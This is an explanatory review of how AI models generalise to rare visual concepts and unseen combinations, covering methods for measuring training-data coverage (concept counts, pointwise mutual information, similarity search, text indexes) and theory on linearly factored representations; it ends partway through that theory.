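# Language models and rare visual concepts: how far they generalise, and how well training-data coverage predicts it

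## What counts as a rare visual concept

A visual concept is any nameable visual thing or property, such as pelican, bicycle or striped. It counts as rare when few of a model's training examples contain it. AI models that draw or recognise pictures learn from very large collections of images and text, much of which developers gather from the web. Dogs and cars appear in these collections in enormous numbers. The shoebill, a large African wading bird, appears much less often, and a shoebill driving a car may not appear at all. Rarity in the training data only loosely matches rarity in the world. Drain covers, for example, are everywhere, but few people photograph and caption them.

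Researchers want to know whether models can handle rare visual concepts, and whether a concept's frequency in the training data predicts whether they will fail on it.

### How the models draw and recognise

A language model can draw by writing SVG (scalable vector graphics), a text format that lists shapes with their coordinates, sizes and colours. A program such as a web browser turns the list into an image. A bicycle wheel, for instance, takes one line giving a circle's centre, radius and rim thickness. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, point out that later shapes cover earlier ones, so a model can build a scene in layers, and that numeric coordinates allow great precision. When they requested a regular octagon, a language model placed the corners correctly, while Qwen-Image, an image generator, failed to produce a clean polygon.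 The drawback is that the model has to express everything as numbers, including where a pelican's bill joins its head.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how diffusion models generate images. In training, a program repeatedly adds a little random noise to a clean image until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo one such step at a time. To make a new picture, the network starts from fresh noise and removes a little of it at each step. An encoder turns the text prompt into numbers that guide the network at every step. According to *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), most current systems do this work on a compressed version of the image and decode the result into pixels at the end.

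CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, matches pictures with text and does not generate images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two encoders together on 400 million captioned images, one for pictures and one for text. The training places matching pictures and captions close together in a shared numerical space and mismatched ones far apart. To recognise a bird, a user writes one candidate caption per species ("a photo of a pelican", "a photo of a heron"). CLIP computes how close the picture is to each caption, converts these similarities into probabilities, and picks the most likely caption.

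Radford and colleagues call this "zero-shot" classification, a term that misleads newcomers because in older computer vision work it usually meant recognising categories that were absent from training. Here it means only that CLIP needs no labelled examples from the test dataset. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, but CLIP's own 400 million training pairs may well have included thousands of pictures of the same kinds of object. A good zero-shot score on pelicans therefore does not show that pelicans were new to the model. To build the training set, the team searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. This cap limits the most common concepts but does not add pictures of rare ones.

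### Four kinds of rarity

People say that a model has "never seen" something when they mean quite different things, and the differences decide what a failure tells us.

The shoebill is a rare visual concept because the training data contain few pictures of it, perhaps none. The model therefore lacks information about how the bird looks, and being good at recombining familiar parts can't fully make up for that. A language model may still learn about the bird's clog-shaped bill from text that describes it.

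A pelican on a bicycle is a rare combination of common things. Training data contain many pictures of pelicans and even more of bicycles, but they lack pictures of the two together, so they don't show details such as where the pelican's feet would go. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) explained that he made this drawing an informal test of language models because he was "pretty sure" that no such SVG file was in circulation. Plainer pairings can be rare too. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which nouns occur with which adjectives in LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images, and found that most of the possible pairings were missing. "Tiny seat" is one of their examples of a pairing that the data rarely or never contain.

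An analogue clock showing twenty to four is a common object in an uncommon state. Advertisers like to set the hands at ten past ten, so a great many pictures of clocks show that time. Uncommon states deserve a separate category from rare combinations because the object has a strong default, although "clock" and "twenty to four" are both concepts and Uselis and colleagues do treat "melted apple" as a pairing of noun and adjective. A model that reproduces the default draws a good clock showing the wrong time. A pelican on a bicycle has no such stock picture, so a bad attempt usually looks bad.

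The last kind of rare concept is a value outside the trained range. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of two to seven circles and then asked them for pictures with zero, one, eight or nine. The models were familiar with circles but had never seen these counts, so they had to extrapolate beyond their training examples.

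A single prompt can mix these difficulties. If a model draws a shoebill on a unicycle badly, the cause may be the bird or the pairing, and one drawing isn't enough to tell which. Researchers therefore measure the two separately. For single concepts, they use concept frequency, the number of training examples that contain the concept. For pairs, they use pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two concepts appear together with how often they would by chance.

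### A small grid

Suppose a toy training set contains pictures of animals with vehicles, and only some of the pairings:

| | bicycle | boat | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | in training | absent | in training |
| **pelican** | absent | in training | in training |
| **shoebill** | absent | absent | absent |

Four of the nine cells are filled, so the combination coverage, the fraction of possible combinations that appear in training, is 44%. The pelican on a bicycle is missing, but its row contains pelicans and its column contains a bicycle. A model that draws it correctly has combined two things it learned separately, which is called compositional generalisation. The dog in a boat would test the same ability.

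Every cell in the shoebill row is empty, so a request for a shoebill in a boat mainly tests whether the model knows what a shoebill looks like, not whether it can combine one with a boat. To avoid confusing the two, Sethi and colleagues chose their training combinations so that every value appeared in at least one of them. Otherwise, as they note, a withheld combination would test an unseen value instead of an unseen pairing. Adding pictures of a shoebill in a boat to the toy set raises coverage only from four cells to five, but it makes the two cells still empty in that row fair tests of combination.

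Real grids are far larger, and the empty part grows faster than the filled part. Uselis and colleagues describe a grid by two numbers: n, the number of values each concept can take, and k, the number of training combinations in which each value appears. The grid has n × n cells and training fills n × k of them, so coverage is k divided by n. If every animal appears with two vehicles, a three-by-three grid is two-thirds full, but a grid of a hundred animals and a hundred vehicles is only 2% full. Each further property, such as colour or weather, multiplies the number of cells. No web crawl will fill such a grid, so a generally useful model has to handle combinations missing from its training data.

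### Between the examples and beyond them

Sizes, counts and angles have a natural order, unlike animals and vehicles, so it matters whether a new value falls between the trained values (interpolation) or outside their range (extrapolation). Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles whose radii were whole numbers from 5 to 20 pixels. Asking these models for a radius of 12.5 pixels tests interpolation, and asking for 25 tests extrapolation.

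*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) had earlier made the same distinctions for models that recognise properties in images. In one example, training contains small hearts and large squares, so large hearts and small squares test composition, because each shape and size is familiar and only the pairing is new. Leaving out some sizes at intervals within the range tests interpolation, and leaving out every size above a threshold tests extrapolation. The paper does not apply the last two tests to shape, because shapes have no intuitive order. Species don't have one either. Nobody can say how far a shoebill lies beyond a pelican, so drawing an unknown bird is neither interpolation nor extrapolation in any measurable sense.

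A request can also be difficult in more than one way. Sethi and colleagues sort test requests on a two-property grid into four categories: the combination was in training; both values were in training but never together; one value is outside the training range; both values are. If a model is trained on two to seven objects, a request for nine red ones is outside the range for number, however often red objects appeared, so it would be a mistake to count a failure there as a failure to combine properties.

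Where the range ends is sometimes a matter of judgement. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) has a clear pair of cases.

The diffusion model had trained on coloured digits against deep red, navy, dark purple and dark brown backgrounds. With the paper's method, it could place a pink digit on black, a background it had not seen. When asked for a white background, it kept the digit pink but used one of the dark trained colours instead. The paper classes black as within the trained colours and white as far outside them. Strictly, no blend of other colours produces pure black, so black is within the trained colours only in the looser sense that all five backgrounds are dark. Angles are similarly hard to classify. Sethi and colleagues trained on rotations from 45 to 315 degrees. An angle of 350 degrees is larger than any of these, but on a circle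 it is only 35 degrees from the nearest.

### Why the distinction matters

A model that draws a familiar scene correctly may have learned how the parts of a scene fit together, or it may be reproducing something close to its training examples. Schott and colleagues distinguish learning the mechanism that produces the images from learning statistical regularities in them. Regularities are enough only where the training data cover most combinations, whereas a mechanism should also work for combinations missing from the data. To find out which a model has learned, we need prompts that we know were rare in the training data.

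The distinction also matters to developers, because rare combinations and rare concepts call for different training data. If a model fails on pelicans riding bicycles, another billion web images will mostly add more pelicans on water and more bicycles in streets. Developers can instead use the same number of images to cover more combinations. For example, four shapes and eight colours make 32 combinations, and 10,000 images can cover 8 of them with 1,250 images each or 24 of them with about 417 each. Sethi and colleagues, working with diffusion models, and Uselis and colleagues, working with recognition models, both found in controlled training that covering more combinations helps more than adding images of each one. Rare concepts need a different remedy, because new combinations of pelicans and boats won't teach a model what a shoebill looks like.

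### What outsiders can know about the training data

All of this assumes access to the training data, which outsiders don't have for frontier language models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found training data among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index also changed its questions, and a harder test may explain part of the fall. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

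New laws have not changed this much. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, and California has required a "high-level summary" since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the resulting statements vague and ineffective. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) fits that description. It gives the size of the data only in broad bands, more than 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text and more than a billion images, and names a single public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's summary, likewise found no individual dataset described apart from Common Crawl. Documents like these can't be used to count how often pelicans appear in the training data.

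Counting pelicans on the public web would not show how rare they are in the training data either. OpenAI's summary also lists synthetic data, which the company generates partly for areas where specialised training data are scarce. Something rare on the web may therefore be less rare in training, and outsiders cannot check.

Some language models have public training data, so researchers can directly compare how often a term appears in the data with how well the model handles it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) did this for clinical abbreviations, using models including OLMo, whose training text, Dolma, is public. The more often an abbreviation appeared with its meaning in the training text, the better the models interpreted it, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Larger models in one family also kept decent accuracy on terms with relatively few examples. This is direct evidence about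 language models, but it concerns words rather than pictures.

For pictures, the best measurements come from CLIP-like models and diffusion models with open or purpose-built training data, and their results apply only partly to language models. Many language models that accept images use CLIP or something like it to read them, so they may well inherit CLIP's weaknesses. The results are less applicable to drawing in SVG. A language model can learn to do this from written descriptions and other people's SVG code as well as from images, so a count of captioned photographs measures only part of the relevant training data. Chen and colleagues found that skill at SVG drawing correlates closely with skill at programming.

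## How training-data coverage is measured

An image model's training set is a very long list of pictures with captions. Nobody has labelled what each picture shows, so researchers who want to know how many pelicans the set contains have to work this out from the captions, the pictures, or both. They search the plain text that language models learn from with tools that match exact strings.

### Counting one concept

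Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often each of 4,029 concepts appears in five public sets of captioned images, the largest of them LAION-400M. To compare each count with how well models handle the concept, they took the concepts from 27 existing tests of recognition, image search and image generation. They used category names such as "goldfish" from the recognition tests and nouns from the captions and prompts in the other tests, so "A man is wearing a hat" gave "man" and "hat".

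The counting procedure has four steps:

1. A program picks out the nouns in each caption and lemmatises them, which means reducing each to its dictionary form. "Two pelicans on a pier" becomes "pelican" and "pier".
2. The program builds a word index, like the one at the back of a book, listing the captions that contain each word. For a concept of several words, it looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that appear on every list.
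3. RAM++, an image-tagging model, estimates for each picture and each concept the probability that the picture contains the concept. The team accepted a tag only at a high threshold, 0.7.
4. The program keeps the examples that both searches found. Their number is the concept frequency.

At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, RAM++ accepted too many wrong images, and the team preferred missing some pelicans to counting herons as pelicans. They chose RAM++ because CLIP and an object detector did poorly on fine distinctions, such as those between bird species. To help RAM++ make these distinctions, they gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4. The description of the least auklet, a small seabird, mentions its stubby orange bill.

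The picture check makes up for the crudeness of the word index. For example, "lab coat" is one of the 4,029 concepts, and the index would accept the caption "our chocolate Lab in his winter coat" because it contains both words, but RAM++ should reject the picture. Both steps take a lot of computing time. For LAION-400M, tagging the pictures would take a single graphics processor 2,070 hours, and building the word index took 7,200 hours on one server.

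### When captions and pictures disagree

Udandarao and colleagues also measured how often captions fail to match their pictures. For each training pair, they listed the concepts RAM++ found in the picture and those the index found in the caption. They called a pair misaligned if the two lists had nothing in common. To check the results, they judged for themselves whether the caption was relevant in 200 random pairs from four of the datasets.

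| Training set | Pairs that share no concept | Irrelevant captions, judged by hand |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.3% | not checked |
| CC-3M | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CC-12M | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| YFCC-15M | 36.5% | 40.5% |

The two columns differ by at most four points, about what chance would produce in samples of 200. YFCC-15M does worst because it consists of Flickr photographs, whose owners often write about the occasion instead of the contents. LAION-400M's low figure is probably due to its filtering, which removed pairs that CLIP rated as poor matches.

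A count based on captions alone therefore wrongly includes a photograph of a hotel lobby captioned "Pelican Hotel" and misses a photograph of a pelican captioned "Day three in Florida". Intersecting the caption search with an image search excludes both. This is reasonable for CLIP and diffusion models, because they learn to connect words with pictures, and neither example connects the word "pelican" with the bird.

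The intersection undercounts, however. The team's statistics give a count of zero for the red-necked grebe, a water bird that people photograph in Europe, Asia and North America. This is more likely a counting error than a real absence from hundreds of millions of web images. The team regarded zeros as unreliable and left them out of its main analysis.

Its figures for the zero-count concepts support this caution. The largest CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised 60% of test pictures of concepts with a count of zero, against 59% for concepts with a count of one to ten. Either the procedure missed real examples, or the model learned enough from similar concepts not to need them. A count of zero was more informative in the much smaller CC-3M, where accuracy was 4% to 5% for zero-count concepts and 12% to 14% for those counted one to ten times.

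### Synonyms and double meanings

Synonyms lower the final count even though the picture check handles them well. Given a good description of a bicycle, RAM++ can tag one whatever the caption calls it. But if the caption reads "my new bike", the index doesn't list the example under "bicycle", so it drops out at the last step. General words have a similar effect, since many owners of Yorkshire terriers will write "my dog" and their photographs add nothing to the count for the breed.

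Double meanings, by contrast, raise counts. The picture check removes some of these errors, but Udandarao and colleagues still suspected double meanings when CLIP models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M did slightly worse on some of the most frequent concepts. Many of these were words with several senses, such as "watch", "fly", "bridge" and "face". Others were broad terms such as "dog". Pictures of dogs vary far more than pictures of golden retrievers, so accuracy on "dog" depends heavily on which pictures the test uses.

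These errors matter less when comparing groups of concepts than when judging a single concept. The team's main result, a log-linear trend between frequency and performance, held whether they counted from captions, pictures or both. Errors can average out across many concepts, but someone who wants to know whether a model has seen many shoebills can't rely on that.

### Counting combinations

The simplest measure of how well training data covers a combination of concepts is the co-occurrence count, the number of training examples that contain all of them. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, used this count to find test examples whose objects each appeared somewhere in the training set but never all in the same example. They applied the caption-and-picture procedure to 945 nouns from two image-search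 tests.

The share of test examples that counted as new combinations depended on whether the query was a caption or a picture. It was 17% to 44%, depending on the training set, when the model had to find a picture for a caption, and 89% to 98% when it had to find a caption for a picture. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the gap to background objects, which pictures contain and captions often leave out. The more objects a researcher lists, the less likely it is that one training example has them all. The count also ignores partial matches, so a picture of a pelican, a bicycle and a lighthouse is new if no training example has all three, even if training covered every pair.

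For test examples with a co-occurrence count of zero, researchers need another number to tell easy cases from hard ones. Wiedemer and colleagues used the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies. For two objects with frequencies f₁ and f₂, it is

geometric mean = √(f₁ × f₂)

and for n objects it is the nth root of the product of all their frequencies. They motivate this with a simple search engine that looks for a pelican on a bicycle by collecting every picture in which it recognises a pelican and then keeping those in which it also recognises a bicycle. Its chance of success is the chance of recognising the pelican multiplied by the chance of recognising the bicycle, so one poorly learned object spoils the result. An ordinary average would hide the scarce object behind the common one. The geometric mean measures only how familiar the parts are, and the number of pictures showing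 them together doesn't enter into it.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, wanted a number for the pairing itself, separate from how common its parts are. They chose pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists have long used to find words that belong together. Suppose that a dataset has N captions, of which n₁ contain one word, n₂ contain another and n₁₂ contain both. If the words were unrelated, chance would put them together in about n₁ × n₂ / N captions. PMI is the natural logarithm of the actual number divided by this expected number:

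PMI = ln( n₁₂ ÷ (n₁ × n₂ / N) )

A PMI of zero means that the words occur together as often as expected by chance. A negative value means they occur together less often than that, and a positive value means more often.

The following counts are invented and describe a dataset of 400 million captions. "Pelican" appears in 40,000 of them, "bicycle" in 2 million, "pier" in 500,000, "unicycle" in 20,000 and "shoebill" in 400.

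| Pair | Captions with both | Expected by chance | PMI | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pelican, bicycle | 20 | 200 | −2.3 | 283,000 |
| pelican, pier | 1,000 | 50 | 3.0 | 141,000 |
| shoebill, unicycle | 1 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 2,800 |

Pelicans and bicycles occur together a tenth as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. Their geometric mean is still the highest in the table because both are common. A researcher using only the geometric mean would expect "pelican, bicycle" to be the easiest of the three pairs, although it is the most unusual by PMI.

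The last row shows that PMI is unreliable for rare words. A single caption mentioning a shoebill and a unicycle gives that pair a higher PMI than pelicans and piers, because chance predicts almost no such captions. To limit this noise, Qu and Xie kept only words that appear more than 10,000 times, which left 21,718 words. PMI in this form therefore suits rare combinations of common things and can't be used for rare concepts.

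Concepts that never occur together cause a different problem, since zero has no logarithm. Qu and Xie add one to every pair count, so if the pelican and the bicycle shared no captions, they would score ln(1/200), or about −5.3. For a test question with several concepts, Qu and Xie average the scores of all the pairs. The question "who is wearing glasses?" with the answer "woman" contains the concepts "wear", "glasses" and "woman", which form three pairs.

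The PMI values in Qu and Xie's paper are much lower, such as −16.3 for "chart" with "pot pie" and −23.9 for "renovation" with "microphone". Qu and Xie divide word counts by the number of words in their vocabulary, and pair counts by the number of possible word pairs, whereas the usual formula divides both by the number of captions. The vocabulary size then almost cancels, leaving about ln(2 × n₁₂ / (n₁ × n₂)). The usual PMI is higher by ln(N/2), which is about 19.1 for N = 400 million captions. On the usual scale, "chart" with "pot pie" is about 2.8, or 16 times as often as chance, and "renovation" with "microphone" is about −4.8, or less than a hundredth as often as chance. The pelican on its bicycle would score −21.4 on Qu and Xie's scale.

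Adding the same constant to every PMI changes neither the ranking of pairs nor any correlation with accuracy. The shift is only roughly constant here, because Qu and Xie also add 10,000 to every single-word count. This doubles the count of a word that only just made the vocabulary, lowering its PMI values by about 0.7, but hardly affects a common word like "bicycle". The distortion is modest, since the PMI values in their printed examples span more than seven points.

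The high score for "chart" and "pot pie" is another example of a double meaning. Qu and Xie match each category by the last word of its name, so for "pot pie" they count "pie", which surely means a pie chart in captions that also mention "chart". They count from captions alone and don't check the pictures to catch such cases. They acknowledge that it's difficult to test how well captions reflect what the pictures show without human-labelled pictures.

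### Styles and actions

Counting works best for objects. Wiedemer and colleagues left out actions and styles because these are harder to identify in a picture. Udandarao and colleagues included actions such as "diving" and "brushing teeth" from one test and textures such as "bumpy" from another. Qu and Xie kept any frequent word, including verbs and adjectives. When they needed words that an image generator could depict, they kept only nouns and adjectives and had a language model reject those that can't be drawn, such as "success".

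### Comparing pictures directly

Another approach avoids words. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used a CLIP image encoder to turn every training and test picture into a list of numbers, and compared pictures by the cosine of the angle between their lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. For each test picture t, they then took the similarity of its closest match in the training set D:

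nearest-neighbour similarity of t = the largest value of s(t, x) over all pictures x in D

This measure picks up style as well as content. One test uses sketches of everyday categories. LAION-400M contains near-copies of 3.1% of these sketches, while ImageNet's training photographs, which show the same categories in a different style, contain near-copies of only 0.04%. CLIP did better on sketches with closer matches, recognising 35% of those whose nearest neighbour scored 0.38 and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

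Mayilvahanan and colleagues then tested whether the close matches caused the good results. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus ImageNet's training photographs, and removed the 8.3 million images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was. A CLIP model trained on the rest recognised 44.8% of the sketches, compared with 50.2% for a model trained on the full set. They would have expected about 14% from a model trained only on ImageNet with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success on sketches, and a measure based on the single closest image leaves out most of what matters.

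A similarity score doesn't identify what two pictures have in common. The nearest neighbour of a pelican on a bicycle might be a photograph of a man cycling along a beach, which could score fairly high despite having no pelican in it. The score also comes from a CLIP model, so it may share weaknesses with the CLIP models being tested. It doesn't settle which images belong to a style, either. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove every sketch from the training data, partly because they saw no clear way to decide whether a tattoo, or a small drawing on an object in a photograph, is a sketch.

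### Searching the text that language models learn from

A language model can learn about pelicans from text, so its training text matters as well. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) indexes 5 trillion tokens of open text, including Dolma, the training text of the OLMo models. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there, so all the places where "pelican riding a bicycle" begins are next to each other. A program finds the first and last of these by repeatedly halving the range it searches, then calculates the count from the distance between them. This takes about 20 milliseconds for a phrase of any length.

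The index also accepts queries that combine terms, such as "(pelican OR pelicans) AND (bicycle OR bike)", so a researcher can include any synonyms they think of. But these queries match whole documents, where two terms are less likely to be related than in a caption. The average document has 857 tokens, and Liu and colleagues found some with as many as 20 million. A document that mentions a pelican in one chapter and a bicycle in another would count as a match.

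*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) offers similar searches over other public collections and lists which models trained on them, marking cases where the public collection differs from the real training data. OpenWebText, for example, only approximates GPT-2's training data.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu et al., 2025) extended exact search to 46 terabytes of text, including three Common Crawl collections from early 2025. Its compressed index takes up 44% of the space of the original text, and anyone can query it through a web page. It searches for characters rather than whole words, so a search for "pelican" also finds "pelicans", but a search for "cat" also finds "catalogue". OpenAI names Common Crawl as a source for GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can count how often "pelican" appears in a part of the web that such models draw on, but they can't tell how much of that text the developers kept.

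Exact search also works on image captions. To test image generators on public figures, Udandarao and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-Aesthetics for the names of 50,000 people and found about 10,000 of them. Full names suit this method because they have few synonyms.

### Tracing a model's output, and the problem of drawing code

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts from what a model has written and looks for the same wording in its training data. It works on the OLMo models, whose complete training data, 4.6 trillion tokens, are open. It first finds every passage of the output that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It keeps the most distinctive passages, those made of many or uncommon words, then fetches up to ten training documents for each and ranks them by relevance. For example, a user who asks an OLMo model for a story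 in the style of Tolkien can see that the story's phrase "I'm going on an adventure" also appears in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

The system finds only matching words. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document need not have caused the output. Finding no match is also weak evidence that an idea is new, since a model may have learned it from text that phrases it differently.

SVG drawings of a particular subject are hard to count in training data. The word "pelican" may appear in a comment, in a file name or nowhere, so a word search will miss the drawings that never name their subject. Searching for the code itself doesn't help much either, because two people who draw a pelican will choose different coordinates throughout.

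*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar failure in programs. The researchers renamed variables and other identifiers in pieces of code and checked whether OLMoTrace still ranked the true source near the top of its results. It did better than a rival method on pieces of seven tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on pieces longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the matching passage into short fragments that many documents share. Coordinates in a drawing probably have the same effect, and a drawing contains far more coordinates than a program contains new names. No one has yet shown a reliable way to count drawings of pelicans in a collection of SVG files.

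### Finding concepts without a preset list

Most of these counts start from a word that a researcher chose, so they miss concepts that nobody thought of. Some newer tools try to find the concepts in the data itself. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild the numerical description of an image from a large set of units, only a few of which are active for each image. This restriction pushes each unit to respond to one recurring visual pattern. Researchers look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and decide what concept it represents. They can then measure how strongly that concept is present in every image and locate it within the image. The method needs no captions and can find patterns that have no common name. It may still work badly for rare concepts, because a network that must describe millions of images with a limited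 number of units is unlikely to use one for the shoebill.

*From Modalities to Propositions* (2026) describes each driving scene with a collection of short, separate statements instead of one long caption. The researchers found that a long caption dilutes each concept in it. When they searched for two or three concepts at once, the match with captions did not improve, but the combined match with the separate statements did. This let them retrieve rare combinations that a search for any one frequent concept would miss. The method also handles actions, which the object counts leave out. The most common actions in the data are keeping to the middle of the lane and following another car, while U-turns are rare.

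*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), an open project for training multimodal language models, assigns concepts to images from a fixed list without using captions. Its developers used a pair of encoders to match each image with the concepts whose names lie closest to it, and then sampled images with rarer concepts more often. The resulting set of 85 million images is public, and is one of the few training sets for multimodal language models with concept counts that outsiders could check. Because the method picks the closest names, every image gets a fixed number of concepts, even if none of them fits well.

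With such labels, researchers can summarise coverage for whole tables of concepts. *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (2026) computes coverage for each pairing of a category with a concept, and reports the share of pairings that have no coverage. In the earlier grid of three animals and three vehicles, five of the nine cells were empty, so this share would be 56%, which is 100% minus the combination coverage. The paper also accepts labels with a degree of confidence, so an uncertain pelican label can count for less than a certain one. It also notes that equal numbers of pictures per category don't guarantee equal coverage of the pairings. For example, a dataset could have as many pictures of pelicans as of dogs, but with every pelican on water.

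### Using open data in place of closed data

Researchers can't count concepts in closed training sets, so they often count them in an open one and assume that the proportions are similar. Some evidence supports this assumption. Udandarao and colleagues compared concept frequencies across four of their datasets, which differ more than a hundredfold in size and were filtered differently, and found correlations from 0.63 to 0.97. Qu and Xie found that pointwise mutual information (PMI) calculated from LAION-400M predicted the accuracy of a multimodal language model built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, at least as well as it predicted the accuracy of one built on a CLIP trained on LAION-400M.

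Those datasets all took their pictures and captions from the web, but developers now often have a model write new captions for web pictures, which changes the counts. *LAION-BVD* (2026) compared 300 million machine-written captions with 300 million original web captions from another collection. The machine-written captions were mostly longer, but they mentioned the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories about 21 million times, against 141 million in the web captions. The two collections contain different pictures, so the captions may not account for the whole gap. Still, a concept that is common in web captions may be about seven times rarer in the captions used to train a newer model.

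## Theory and experiments on recognising unseen combinations

A recognition model turns each picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and a classifier uses the vector to identify what the picture shows. In CLIP, the vectors of the candidate captions serve as the classifier. To recognise a pelican on a bicycle without having been trained on that combination, the model has to produce a vector that the classifier identifies as both a pelican and a bicycle. Theorists have worked out which arrangements of vectors make this possible, and experimenters have trained image classifiers on chosen combinations to see whether such an arrangement arises.

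### Representations that add up

A representation is linearly factored if the vector for each picture is the sum of one vector per concept. The vector for an orange square is then an orange vector plus a square vector, and the vectors for orange circles and orange hearts include the same orange vector.

The following numbers are invented, and real models use hundreds of numbers per picture instead of two. Suppose that training contains three of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes:

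| | square | circle |
|---|---|---|
| **blue** | (1, 4) | (2, 7) |
| **orange** | not in training | (4, 6) |

Changing the blue circle to an orange circle adds (2, −1). In a linearly factored representation, changing blue to orange adds the same vector whatever the shape. The blue square is at (1, 4), so the orange square must be at (1, 4) + (2, −1) = (3, 3).

A colour classifier learned from the three seen combinations can then work on the fourth. For example, the score "three times the first number minus the second" is −1 for the blue square and the blue circle and 6 for the orange circle, so a classifier can call anything above 2.5 orange. The orange square also scores 6. If the representation weren't factored, an orange square might be at (1, 7) and score −4, so the classifier would label it blue. Adding orange squares to the training data would fix that error, but developers would have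 to do the same for every other missing combination.

In the earlier grid of animals and vehicles, three of the seen combinations give the vector for the pelican on a bicycle:

dog on bicycle − dog in car + pelican in car.

Nothing of the kind is possible for the shoebill, which has no vector to add.

### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues proved that two training combinations per value are enough for a model with this structure. If two concepts have n values each and every value appears in two training combinations, a linear classifier can get all the remaining combinations right. The earlier grid of 100 animals and 100 vehicles would therefore be enough, with only 2% of its combinations seen in training.

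For each seen combination, the proof averages the vectors of its pictures and subtracts the overall average, so that other properties such as position cancel out. Each result is the sum of two unknown vectors, one for each of its concepts, which gives 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors. The proof then solves these equations and builds a classifier for each concept that keeps only the part of a picture's vector belonging to that concept.

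The assumptions are strong. The representation must be exactly factored, every seen combination must have the same number of pictures, and the other properties must vary evenly within each combination. The concept vectors must also be as independent of one another as possible, so that no mixture of shape vectors equals a colour vector. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption can fail as the number of values grows, since a model may represent many values in a few dimensions.

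The middle step also has a small gap. Uselis and colleagues write that the 2n equations fix the 2n unknowns, but strictly one more equation is needed, because adding any vector to all the colour vectors and subtracting it from all the shape vectors leaves every sum unchanged. They prove earlier that the centred vectors of each concept sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation.

### The seen combinations must be linked

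The proof assumes that the pairings link all the colours and shapes in a single loop. The first colour appears with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third, and so on until the last colour, which appears with the last shape and the first. The proposition omits this condition but is false without it.

Suppose that red and blue appear only as squares and circles, while green and yellow appear only as hearts and stars. Each colour and each shape then appears in two combinations. If a combination is represented by the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, adding some vector to red and blue and subtracting it from square and circle changes none of the eight seen sums. The data therefore can't determine the sum for a red heart. A colour classifier could also have learned to use shape to tell red and blue from green and yellow. A red heart would then give it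 conflicting evidence, because the colour would suggest red and the shape would suggest green or yellow.

In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) worked out the general rule for when a model can extend to unseen combinations. They assume that each concept contributes a separate term to the probability of an image, which is a looser form of adding up because one combination can still produce many different images. Two seen combinations are linked if they share a value, and combinations linked directly or through others form a group. A model can extend to every combination of the values within a group, but not to combinations that take values from different groups. They also proved that, under these assumptions, no method can do better.

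In the grid of animals and vehicles, the car links dogs to pelicans. Without the picture of a pelican in a car, pelicans would be linked only to boats, and the training data would imply nothing about pelicans on bicycles.

For an n-by-n grid, 2n − 1 well-chosen combinations are enough, one fewer than in the loop. For a 100-by-100 grid, that is 199 combinations, whereas Mahajan and colleagues derive a bound of about 1,500 random draws on average. Web data probably meet the condition for most everyday concepts, since people, tables and grass appear with almost everything. The requirement that the representation be factored is harder to meet.

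### Whether ordinary training finds the right classifier

Uselis and colleagues' proof builds its classifier by solving equations. Ordinary training only requires a classifier to fit the seen combinations, and several may do so. With the invented numbers above, for example, a classifier could add the two numbers and label any total above 9.5 orange. It would correctly label the blue square (5), the blue circle (9) and the orange circle (10), but it would label the unseen orange square (6) blue.

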